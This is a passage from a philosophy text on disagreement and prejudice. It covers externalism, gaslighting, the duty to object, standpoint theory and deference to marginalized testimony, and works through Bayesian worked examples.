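The argument relies on comparing Charles's case with a standard case against externalism. Mary sees a red sculpture in a gallery. A gallery assistant falsely tells her that a hidden red light would make anything there look red, but she ignores him and keeps trusting her eyes. Most philosophers think her belief that the sculpture is red is no longer justified, even though her eyesight is reliable. Charles also ignores apparently good evidence that he is unreliable, so anyone who thinks he is justified and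 Mary isn't must explain the difference. Srinivasan suggests that when false beliefs help sustain oppression, people care less about whether someone has been conscientious and more about whether those beliefs have distorted that person's view of the world.

This also explains why Srinivasan considers Radha blameless but not justified. Radha lives in rural India and believes that she deserves her husband's beatings. She has thought about it carefully, and everyone she knows believes it too. Charles, by contrast, may be justified but slightly to blame, because he would have kept his belief just as stubbornly if the Master had been right.

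Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, shares Srinivasan's political outlook but thinks these cases are too simple. In her example, Alice, a white woman, gradually comes to feel that her colleague Liam, a Black man, speaks to her more dismissively than he does to men. When she confronts him, he denies it. He says that people constantly accuse him of aggression because of a stereotype about Black men, and he reminds her of several times when he was exceptionally polite. Being good at noticing sexism doesn't make Alice good at noticing her own racism. So if she dismisses all this because she is sure that things are as they seem to her, Johnson King thinks her belief is poorly justified, even if Liam really does treat her in a sexist way.

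Johnson King then presents a dilemma about Nour and Charles. If they have no idea that they are good at detecting prejudice, it is odd for them to trust a feeling that seems to come from nowhere, and their beliefs don't look well justified after all. If they have some idea that they are good at it, perhaps from long experience, an internalist can also count them as justified, because they can find this reason by reflection.

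Some arithmetic shows why it matters whether Nour has such a reason. Suppose one host in five is racist, and 90 per cent of racist hosts give her this feeling. If 2 per cent of the other hosts also give it to her, the feeling is right 92 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of them do, it is right only 36 per cent of the time. The feeling may be the same in both cases, so to find out which describes her, she would have to learn more about the people who have made her suspicious before, including those who turned out to be innocent.

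Part of this dispute may be about the word "justified". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who discusses Srinivasan's cases, thinks it has more than one sense. An onlooker who knows that Charles is reliable can say that he would lose knowledge if he gave in to the Master, a real loss that internalists can easily overlook. But Marie can't follow the advice "keep your belief if you are reliable", because she doesn't know whether she is more like Charles or Alice. Johnson King's view suits her better because it requires her to earn her confidence by asking how her evidence might be incomplete or distorted and by looking for more.

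The internalist view has an awkward result too, which Johnson King accepts. If oppression has damaged someone's self-esteem so badly that she never asks whether she might be a good judge, she hasn't done this work, so her beliefs are less justified. That seems harsh, but her beliefs can be less justified without her being to blame for them.

### Confidence without knowing who is better placed

Marie may have no evidence of prejudice and little idea how Tony's judgement compares with her own. Sherman (2015), in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, calls someone an unconfirmed peer when you cannot tell whether he is your peer. If Marie's reliability is 0.8 and Tony's could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the archivists' formula gives her a credence in her own answer anywhere from 0.73 down to 0.31. Sherman thinks the ideal response might be to adopt the whole range. Since philosophers dispute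 whether such "mushy" credences make sense, he proposes a rule that doesn't require them.

He calls it the Earn-a-Spine View. Marie should ask herself whether either she or Tony is more likely to be right and, if so, why. She may trust herself more than him if she can name an advantage and is justified in thinking she has it. If she can't, she should treat him as a peer. A vague sense of superiority isn't enough, because she could then build up a record of success just by disagreeing with people, as in Elga's argument for the equal weight view.

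Sherman limits what can count as an advantage:

- She can't rely on an advantage that she knows Tony disputes, unless she can support it with evidence or standards that she reasonably thinks he accepts.
- She can't cite a weakness she merely suspects in him if he has as much reason to suspect it in her.
- She can't cite new evidence of her own if he has probably found just as much.

These limits protect well against abuse. Marie can't just say that Tony may be prejudiced if he can equally suspect her of prejudice against men. But if she has spoken to two women who worked with the candidate, and Tony has only met him at conferences, she can name an advantage that Tony should recognise. He can also challenge it, for example by showing that the two women weren't there at the time. Sherman admits that people will often overrate themselves under his rule, but he thinks a stated reason is easier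 to correct than a feeling.

The rule also helps Marie by requiring her to have a reason before she treats Tony as her superior. That he sounds sure is a poor reason unless his confidence has been a good guide in the past. Someone who habitually defers may find that she has never had a better reason than the other person's confidence.

Sherman isn't writing about identity prejudice, though, and one of his arguments doesn't suit Marie. He says people are biased in their own favour, so if you can't think of any advantage despite that bias, you probably have none. Marie may be biased against herself, in which case her failure to think of one is weaker evidence that she has none. Requiring her to use standards Tony accepts could also give him too much power. If he gave no weight to women's accounts of harassment, Marie would seem to lose her best reason. She can answer that he relies on firsthand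 accounts everywhere else, so he already accepts the standard and is failing to apply it here.

### Gaslighting

So far Marie's opponents have disputed her beliefs about the candidate, but an opponent can also dispute her ability to judge. Gaslighting is an especially harmful way of doing this. The term comes from the film *Gaslight*, in which Gregory sets out to make his wife Paula think she is losing her mind. In *Gaslighting* (2024), Kate Abramson regards Gregory as a caricature, since most real gaslighters aren't consciously trying to drive anyone mad.

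Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2022), in *Dilemmatic gaslighting*, goes further and argues that gaslighting is defined by the choice the victim faces. It requires no particular intention or prejudice, and the victim needn't have suffered any earlier epistemic injustice. As Kirk-Giannini (2025) explains in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, she can trust the gaslighter, which gives her good reason to doubt her own competence, or she can reject what he tells her and deal with the consequences of concluding that he is unreliable, manipulative or even malicious. Those consequences may be severe if he is her husband or her head of department.

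In the terms used to discuss disagreement, the gaslighter gives his victim misleading higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that she has judged her other evidence badly. The Master offers ordinary testimony when he tells Charles that the jokes are harmless, and higher-order evidence when he adds that Charles is oversensitive. Charles can't answer the charge of oversensitivity by describing the jokes again, because it casts doubt on how he interprets them.

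This kind of evidence can be very powerful if the victim trusts the person who provides it. Suppose Paula thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her memory is failing. She believes Gregory would tell her about a lapse in 90 per cent of cases if her memory were failing and in 5 per cent if it weren't. After he reports one lapse, her estimate rises to 49 per cent, and after a second, independent report, to 94 per cent. Paula has updated correctly from a false belief about Gregory's honesty. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, describes gaslighting as a form of domination that induces "rational acquiescence" and gradually isolates the victim. Isolation deprives Paula of the people who could tell her that her memory is fine.

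Philosophers disagree about whether gaslighting is mainly an epistemic wrong. Spear writes in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2020) that it looks like a paradigm of epistemic injustice, because the gaslighter undermines his victim's view of herself as someone who can judge independently. But Spear reports that Abramson's 2014 analysis denies that gaslighting has crucial epistemic dimensions, and Bagnoli also denies that it is an epistemic wrong. These views may be more compatible than they sound, since domination could be what makes gaslighting so bad even if the gaslighter achieves it by giving his victim reasons to distrust herself.

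Honest disagreement can also make people doubt themselves, so it is important to distinguish it from gaslighting. Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, sets out Kirk-Giannini's conditions for gaslighting. The gaslighter must tell his victim something that, if true, would give her good reason to think that she lacks *basic* competence in some area. He must not know that it is true or that she lacks this competence, and she must give his word significant weight. The friends at the restaurant don't meet these conditions, because a wrong answer to one sum suggests only a slip. Someone who knows that a friend has dementia and tells her so doesn't meet them either.

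The Master probably meets the theory's conditions for gaslighting, even if he is sincere. This may seem too harsh on him, and the theory has trouble with other sincere mistakes. Suppose a doctor honestly misreads a scan and tells a patient that her memory is damaged. He seems to meet the same conditions, but few people would call him a gaslighter.

The victim may find it more useful to watch what happens when she asks for evidence. An honest doctor will show her the scan and let her get a second opinion. An honest opponent who thinks she is oversensitive can say which incidents she has misread and how he knows. If an opponent answers every piece of evidence with another remark about her character, she has much less reason to trust him. Paula could write down where she puts things, or ask someone who doesn't depend on Gregory. This would test her memory without her first having to decide whether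 he is lying.

### Deciding whether to speak

Marie still has to decide what to say. She could be confident about the candidate and sensibly keep quiet, or be unsure and still have a duty to report what she has heard.

Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, argues that people have a duty to object to claims they think are false or unwarranted. An objection is an assertion meant to correct the record, and it can fulfil the duty even if nobody is likely to accept it. The duty is partly moral, because false claims can ruin people's lives. It is also partly epistemic, so someone who knows that a colleague is relying on an inaccurate data set should tell her even if nothing practical depends on it.

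Nobody can object to everything, so Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity, which leaves people some freedom about when and how to give. But sometimes people don't have that freedom. A cancer researcher who has found a treatment useless and often harmful must say so when a colleague speaks hopefully about it, much as someone who passes a drowning child must help *that* child.

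Lackey holds that the strength of the duty also depends on what other people do and on one's social status. If several people have already corrected a mistake, you may have no need to join in. If a professor makes a sexist remark, a tenured white male colleague has a greater duty to object than a Black woman in a junior post, because people are more likely to listen to him and he has less to lose. She may lose her job or get a reputation for being angry or whiny. People also stop listening to anyone who objects too often, and she can object fewer times before that happens. If she objects anyway, she often does more than duty requires.

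Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger as evidence that status affects influence. Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. The harassers used significantly fewer slurs after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. This shows that a high-status objector can change how people behave, though it is weaker evidence that he changes their beliefs.

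For Marie, these considerations conflict. She may be the only person in the room who knows about the candidate's conduct, which makes her duty stronger, but she may also have the most to lose. She can reduce the conflict by telling her colleagues what the two women described and asking the department to check before it votes. She then needn't claim to be certain, and her colleagues can assess the evidence directly instead of judging it by her tone of voice. She could also raise it privately with the head of department, if that is safer.

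If status affects the duty to speak up partly because it affects whether people listen, then the more prejudiced an audience is, the weaker the duty of someone like Marie to speak to it. This would be a bad result if nobody else had to speak, but Lackey thinks the duty may belong to groups as well as individuals, and that people with more standing should take on more of it. Adam could ask Marie whether she wants his support and then raise her concerns himself. He should say they are hers, because otherwise he may get the credit for them.

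Her colleagues also have to decide what her silence means. Sanford Goldberg argues that people in a conversation may assume, unless they have reason to think otherwise, that someone who stays silent accepts what they have heard, because conversation is cooperative and silent dissent misleads people. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that silence has too many other causes for this to be a safe assumption. People keep quiet because they are tired, shy or distracted, because their culture discourages open dissent, because they are saving their objections for something more important, or because the consequences of objecting would be too serious for them. Often nobody else can tell which of these applies. Goldberg treats such cases as exceptions, but Lackey thinks they are too common for that, especially where people differ in power. Dotson's work on silencing supports Lackey,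 since people may hold back what they expect an audience to mishandle. If Marie stops arguing halfway through the meeting, Adam has little reason to conclude that Tony has persuaded her.

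## Whether social position makes some people better judges

The remedy for prejudice discussed so far is to rank people by competence, whatever their identity, but identity can affect competence. If men who mistreat women behave well in front of other men, Marie has probably seen more of such mistreatment than Adam or Tony has, because she is a woman. Standpoint theory holds that, for similar reasons, people with less power are often better placed to answer many questions about how a society treats people.

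### What people learn from their position

The idea goes back to Karl Marx and his followers, who thought workers could see how employers exploited them more easily than the employers could. Feminist theorists such as Nancy Hartsock later extended it to women. Their theory makes two main claims. The first, situated knowledge, is that social position affects what people know, because it affects what they experience and which concepts they have for describing it. This applies to everyone, including company directors, who know things about boardrooms that cleaners don't. The second and bolder claim, epistemic advantage, is that on some matters a marginalized position helps people know more, or reason better, than people in dominant positions.

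Briana Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, collects several reasons for the bolder claim. People who experience sexism or racism have more evidence of it and get into the habit of noticing it. They also have to anticipate how more powerful people see things, who seldom have to do the same for them. In Wu's simulations, the ignored group also did better because it used everyone's results.

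In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) adds that marginalized people often find that a stereotype doesn't match them or the people they know, which gives them a reason to doubt it. People in dominant positions may get misleading evidence, because others sometimes act out the stereotype in front of them to avoid trouble.

None of this guarantees that a marginalized person judges well. Toole accepts Lidal Dror's point that oppressed people can absorb the ideas used to justify their oppression, as Radha did when she concluded that she deserved her husband's beatings. The arguments make an advantage likely on some questions, but they don't show how large it is. Tilton treats identifying those questions as an empirical matter.

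### Experience or reflection

Most standpoint theorists therefore say people must achieve a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how power works in their society. The usual method is consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences and look for patterns. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, recalls Fricker's example of sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women could feel that something was wrong but struggled to say what, and they worked it out by talking to one another.

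If a standpoint takes work, can a man do the work and achieve a feminist one? Sharon Crasnow says that marginalization is necessary but not sufficient for the advantage, while Maureen Linker says that it is neither. Toole thinks they are partly talking about different things. On Toole's view, only people in a certain position have certain experiences, so the position is necessary for any advantage that comes directly from those experiences. But anyone can achieve the standpoint, because people can learn from what others tell them about their experiences.

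Tilton argues for the same conclusion by showing what the opposing view implies. If only marginalized people can achieve a standpoint, and everyone without one misses something important, then people in dominant positions can never properly understand the oppression of others. Tilton calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and gives a counterexample. Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist, published an influential book on rape in 1975 that relied on the stereotype of Black men as rapists. Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had already criticised that stereotype in 1972 and explained how it harmed Black women. One such case is enough to refute the claim that white people can't understand such harms, but it doesn't show how many do. Tilton stresses that gaining this understanding is hard work and that it is difficult to judge whether anyone has done enough of it.

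### Whether people in different positions can be peers

Suppose a man and a woman hear a colleague make a remark in a meeting, and she thinks it was sexist but he doesn't. They are equally intelligent and careful, so they seem to be peers, but she has heard many similar remarks and seen what followed. *Epistemic Peerhood and Standpoint Theory* argues that two people can be equally familiar with the evidence and equally free from bias, yet differ in how likely they are to be mistaken, because one has the special knowledge needed to evaluate that evidence. If so, people in different social positions may never be peers on such questions.

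This reasoning could make peers very rare, but only if many social differences affected the answer at once, and for most remarks they don't. For example, six ways of dividing people in two, such as by gender, race and disability, produce 64 combinations. If all six differences affected the answer, a person might have peers only within her own combination.

Toole accepts that the man and the woman may not be peers. She says that someone has an epistemic advantage on a question when they are more likely to be correct because they have more relevant evidence or handle it more competently. More evidence alone may not give a person this advantage, since someone who handles it badly may be less likely to be correct. Toole compares achieving a standpoint to training as an expert. A doctor and a patient can read the same medical file, and only the doctor sees that the symptoms point to high blood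 pressure. Similarly, someone who has been through consciousness-raising may recognise harassment where another person sees harmless flirting.

The comparison works well for concepts and attention but is weaker for feedback. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, and weather forecasters find out the next day, but nobody later confirms whether a judgment about the remark in the meeting was correct. Long experience can therefore make someone more confident without making her more accurate, and it is hard to check whether her accuracy has improved.

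An alternative is to widen the definition of a peer. Treating the woman as an expert and the man as a novice suggests that he should simply defer and that she has nothing to learn from him. Yet sociologists and the people they study often correct one another. On the wider definition, two people are peers on a question tied to social position when they meet three conditions:

- **Access.** They have roughly equal practical access to a common pool of evidence, which includes other people's accounts of their experience.
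- **Ability.** They are roughly equally able to reason about the subject, and equally careful.
- **Virtue.** They are roughly equally fair-minded, including in how they receive what others tell them.

A man can then be a mother's peer on how to run a maternity ward if he has access to what mothers say about giving birth and takes it seriously. The word "practical" keeps the definition from counting everyone with an internet connection as a peer. For example, two researchers don't have equal access if only one of them watched a series of lessons and the other can no longer find out what happened in them.

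Peers in this wide sense needn't give each other equal weight. The argument is that marginalized people contribute evidence others couldn't have produced for themselves. So when a disagreement concerns their marginalization, the person in the dominant position should sometimes give the marginalized person's view more weight than his own, while she revises her view only a little. But if he produces good evidence that she misread the situation, she should revise it further.

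It is hard to see why, on this proposal, the man should give the woman's view extra weight. If her experiences are already part of their shared evidence and he has considered them properly, they have already affected his view, and he would be counting them twice. If she can't put everything she has learned into words, he may learn more from her verdict than from her reasons, but then she has evidence that he lacks, and it would be clearer to call her his epistemic superior on this question. The virtue condition also means that the advice doesn't apply to men who discount what women tell them, although they need it most.

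Uneven weighting can be right without any special rule. Suppose one in five borderline remarks really is sexist, and the man and the woman have the following records.

| | Calls a sexist remark sexist | Calls a harmless remark sexist | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Man | 40% | 5% | 84% |

Their overall records are almost equal. Before learning what the other thinks, she should be 60 per cent confident that the remark was sexist, and he should be 14 per cent confident. If their errors are independent, both should move to about 49 per cent once they learn that they disagree. He should move about three times as far as she does because he misses most sexist remarks, so his seeing nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the remark wasn't sexist.

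The result depends on how well she tells the two kinds of remark apart. If she also called 40 per cent of harmless remarks sexist, she would start at 36 per cent and both should finish at 26. Noticing more sexism is an advantage only if false alarms don't increase too much as well.

### Deferring to people about their own experience

Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, go further than extra weight. In their main example, a non-binary person tells someone who isn't non-binary to take down a restaurant's sign for an all-gender toilet. The sign shows a mermaid or an alien, and the speaker says that such signs are harmful but doesn't explain why. Pearlman and Williams think the listener ought to believe this, unless there is a strong reason not to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

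- **E1.** Members of a marginalized group know more than outsiders about the experiences that come with belonging to it.
- **E2.** If someone knows more than you about a matter, assures you that something is so, and gives you no good reason for doubt, you have good reason to believe her.
- **E3.** Refusing to believe her would be disrespectful, and would add to a long history of ignoring people like her.
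- **E4.** So outsiders ought to believe members of such a group about these experiences, unless something overrides the duty.

E1 is most plausible when the speaker describes an experience, such as feeling mocked by the sign. One person's experience is weaker evidence that such signs harm non-binary people in general, though the speaker's is still better evidence than the listener's. E3 is the most doubtful premise, because respect requires a fair hearing, which can still end in disagreement.

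Pearlman and Williams also distinguish believing someone from acting on what she says. Suppose a friend tells you that a teacher once molested her, but she has lied about a related matter before. You may not be able to believe her fully, but you should still comfort her and warn her if a film contains sexual violence. The same reasoning supports changing the sign. If the harm would be ten times as bad as the cost of a new sign, the owner should replace it whenever the chance that the speaker is right is more than one in ten.

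Acting without belief is harder to justify when someone else bears the consequences. Chamberlain discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, whose female housemates tell him that the three other men in the house are sexist and racist and should leave. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at spotting it unless it is blatant. Chamberlain thinks he should believe the women, provided they seem to have judged carefully. This seems right, but partly because Peter knows he has a poor record of spotting sexism, so he isn't relying on their gender alone.

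David Borman defends a broader kind of deference because, he argues, everyone understands their own interests best. Chamberlain replies that marginalization gives people additional insight. A prisoner he calls Nick told Chamberlain it was a real injustice that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years. Chamberlain believed him, although he couldn't fully explain why. A small deprivation may be much more humiliating when it comes on top of many others, and outsiders find that hard to imagine.

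Chamberlain applies this to men who complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. He would trust the women who disagree, since they are better placed to see how the change fits into a longer history of exclusion. That is a good reason to trust them about the history, but whether an employer treated a particular man unfairly depends on how it compared the candidates, which a candidate can't learn just from getting or losing the job.

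### Objections to deference

Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, objects that deference usually benefits the wrong people. Helen, a freelance journalist, had planned to write a story but offered it to him because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. It was about a kind of poor community in which neither of them had grown up. Táíwò is a professor whose parents entered the United States as skilled workers, and he points out that the advantages behind his being in the conversation also made him unrepresentative. When people defer to whoever is in the room, they may hear even less from people who never get into it.

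He prefers the approach that residents took in Flint, Michigan. In 2014, a month after the city changed its water supply, they reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. State officials insisted that it was safe. The residents worked with scientists who had laboratories to show that the officials' report was wrong. Living in Flint let people notice the problem early, but it took tests to prove that there was lead in the water. The case doesn't count against every kind of deference, since officials would have protected people sooner if they had acted on the complaints before they believed them.

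Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches people much. He writes that "oppression is not a prep school" and thinks trauma is more likely to damage people than to educate them. Pearlman and Williams answer that a history of trauma isn't enough to discredit someone, because otherwise nobody could rely on what refugees say about a war. They agree with him that listeners should seek out people in different positions within a group rather than treat one person as its representative.

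Tilton's main worry is that deference gives people an excuse. If men can't understand sexism, nobody can blame them for failing to, and they needn't try. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, she and Toole develop this into a charge of "epistemic laziness". They point out that someone who merely defers about the sign can't explain to anyone else what was wrong with it, and probably won't recognise a similar mistake next time. Marginalized people then have to do all the thinking. Toole compares standpoints to expertise, and people defer to experts all the time, but she rejects deference here. She and Tilton want listeners to give marginalized people's testimony on these matters "special weight" and then look into the reasons behind it.

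They overstate the case when they say that calls for deference assume outsiders could never find out for themselves. A patient can defer to a doctor without thinking he could never have studied medicine himself. Pearlman and Williams do say that outsiders can't fully grasp some experiences, but their argument requires only that the speaker knows more now. Pearlman and Williams also note that explaining an injury to strangers takes time and can be painful, so a listener who wants to understand should do some reading of their own.

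The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, since both allow the owner to change the sign first and learn about it afterwards. They disagree about what kind of learning is allowed. For Pearlman and Williams, someone who defers treats the question as settled and doesn't investigate with the aim of undermining the speaker. Tilton and Toole want a real inquiry, and anyone who reads widely about such signs has to accept that the speaker's view may turn out to be unusual.

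### When members of a group disagree

When non-binary people disagree about the sign, it is unclear how to defer to them. Pearlman and Williams say that if equally trustworthy members of a group disagree, the listener has no duty to defer to any one of them and may have to suspend belief. If most of the group disagrees with the speaker, the listener should suspend belief or follow the majority. Listeners should not pick the one member who shares their own opinion and call that deference.

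In the case of the remark, the man and the woman had reached a probability of 49 per cent that it was sexist. They could then ask another woman who has the same record and judges independently. If she also thinks the remark was sexist, the probability rises to 85 per cent, and if she doesn't, it falls to 10 per cent. A "no" from her is strong evidence because women with this record seldom miss a sexist remark. One more opinion can change the result this much, so a man who consults only women he expects to agree with him can reach almost any conclusion he wants.

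Some members of a group absorb prejudices against it, like the gay man in Pearlman and Williams's example who says that same-sex attraction is wrong. But if a listener assumes this about every member who contradicts him, he is using his own view to choose his experts, which Christensen's independence principle forbids. Tilton and Toole advise caution for a related reason. Marginalized people who reject a progressive consensus may be mistaken, but dismissing them for disagreeing would protect the consensus from criticism it may deserve.

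### Telling evidence from prejudice

Greenleaf also treated gender as evidence when he dismissed Marge's suspicion as female intuition. But someone who trusts a woman's judgement about a sexist remark can say what women are likely to have learned that bears on the question. Greenleaf can't name anything men learn about murder that women don't, and he ignores how well Marge knew both Dickie and Ripley.

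On this test, identity is a rough guide to experience, so it should matter less as you learn more about the person's experience, much as the carer's view of old people should matter less once she has looked in the pill box. When identity is only weakly linked to experience, it supports only a modest adjustment. The test must also apply to people in powerful positions. If a company director's position has taught him how boards make decisions, a principle based on evidence must count that in his favour on that subject.

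A person's social position can help and mislead her at the same time. Chamberlain imagines that Peter's housemates repeatedly accuse only the non-white men of sexism. Their experience as women still makes them better than Peter at recognising sexism, but a racist stereotype presents non-white men as sexual predators. Peter therefore has a specific reason to think the accusations may be biased, and Chamberlain suggests that he might suspend belief and investigate.

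Toole's example of a city block is a case where social position improves judgment. A non-disabled designer hired to make the block accessible disagrees with a resident who uses a mobility scooter about whether people like her can get into a shop. She has had to learn which entrances she can use, so he should normally treat her as the better judge of this question, though not of what a new ramp would cost. Her advantage shrinks if she moved to the area yesterday, or if he has spent ten years pushing his son's wheelchair along the same street. She also may not know better than he does what blind pedestrians need.

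In the restaurant case, social position doesn't make either friend a better judge. Neither seems to have learned anything as a man or a woman that would help settle whether the share is $43 or $45. Even if one sex were slightly better at arithmetic on average, that wouldn't favor either friend, because they have divided many bills and their equal records already reflect each friend's ability.
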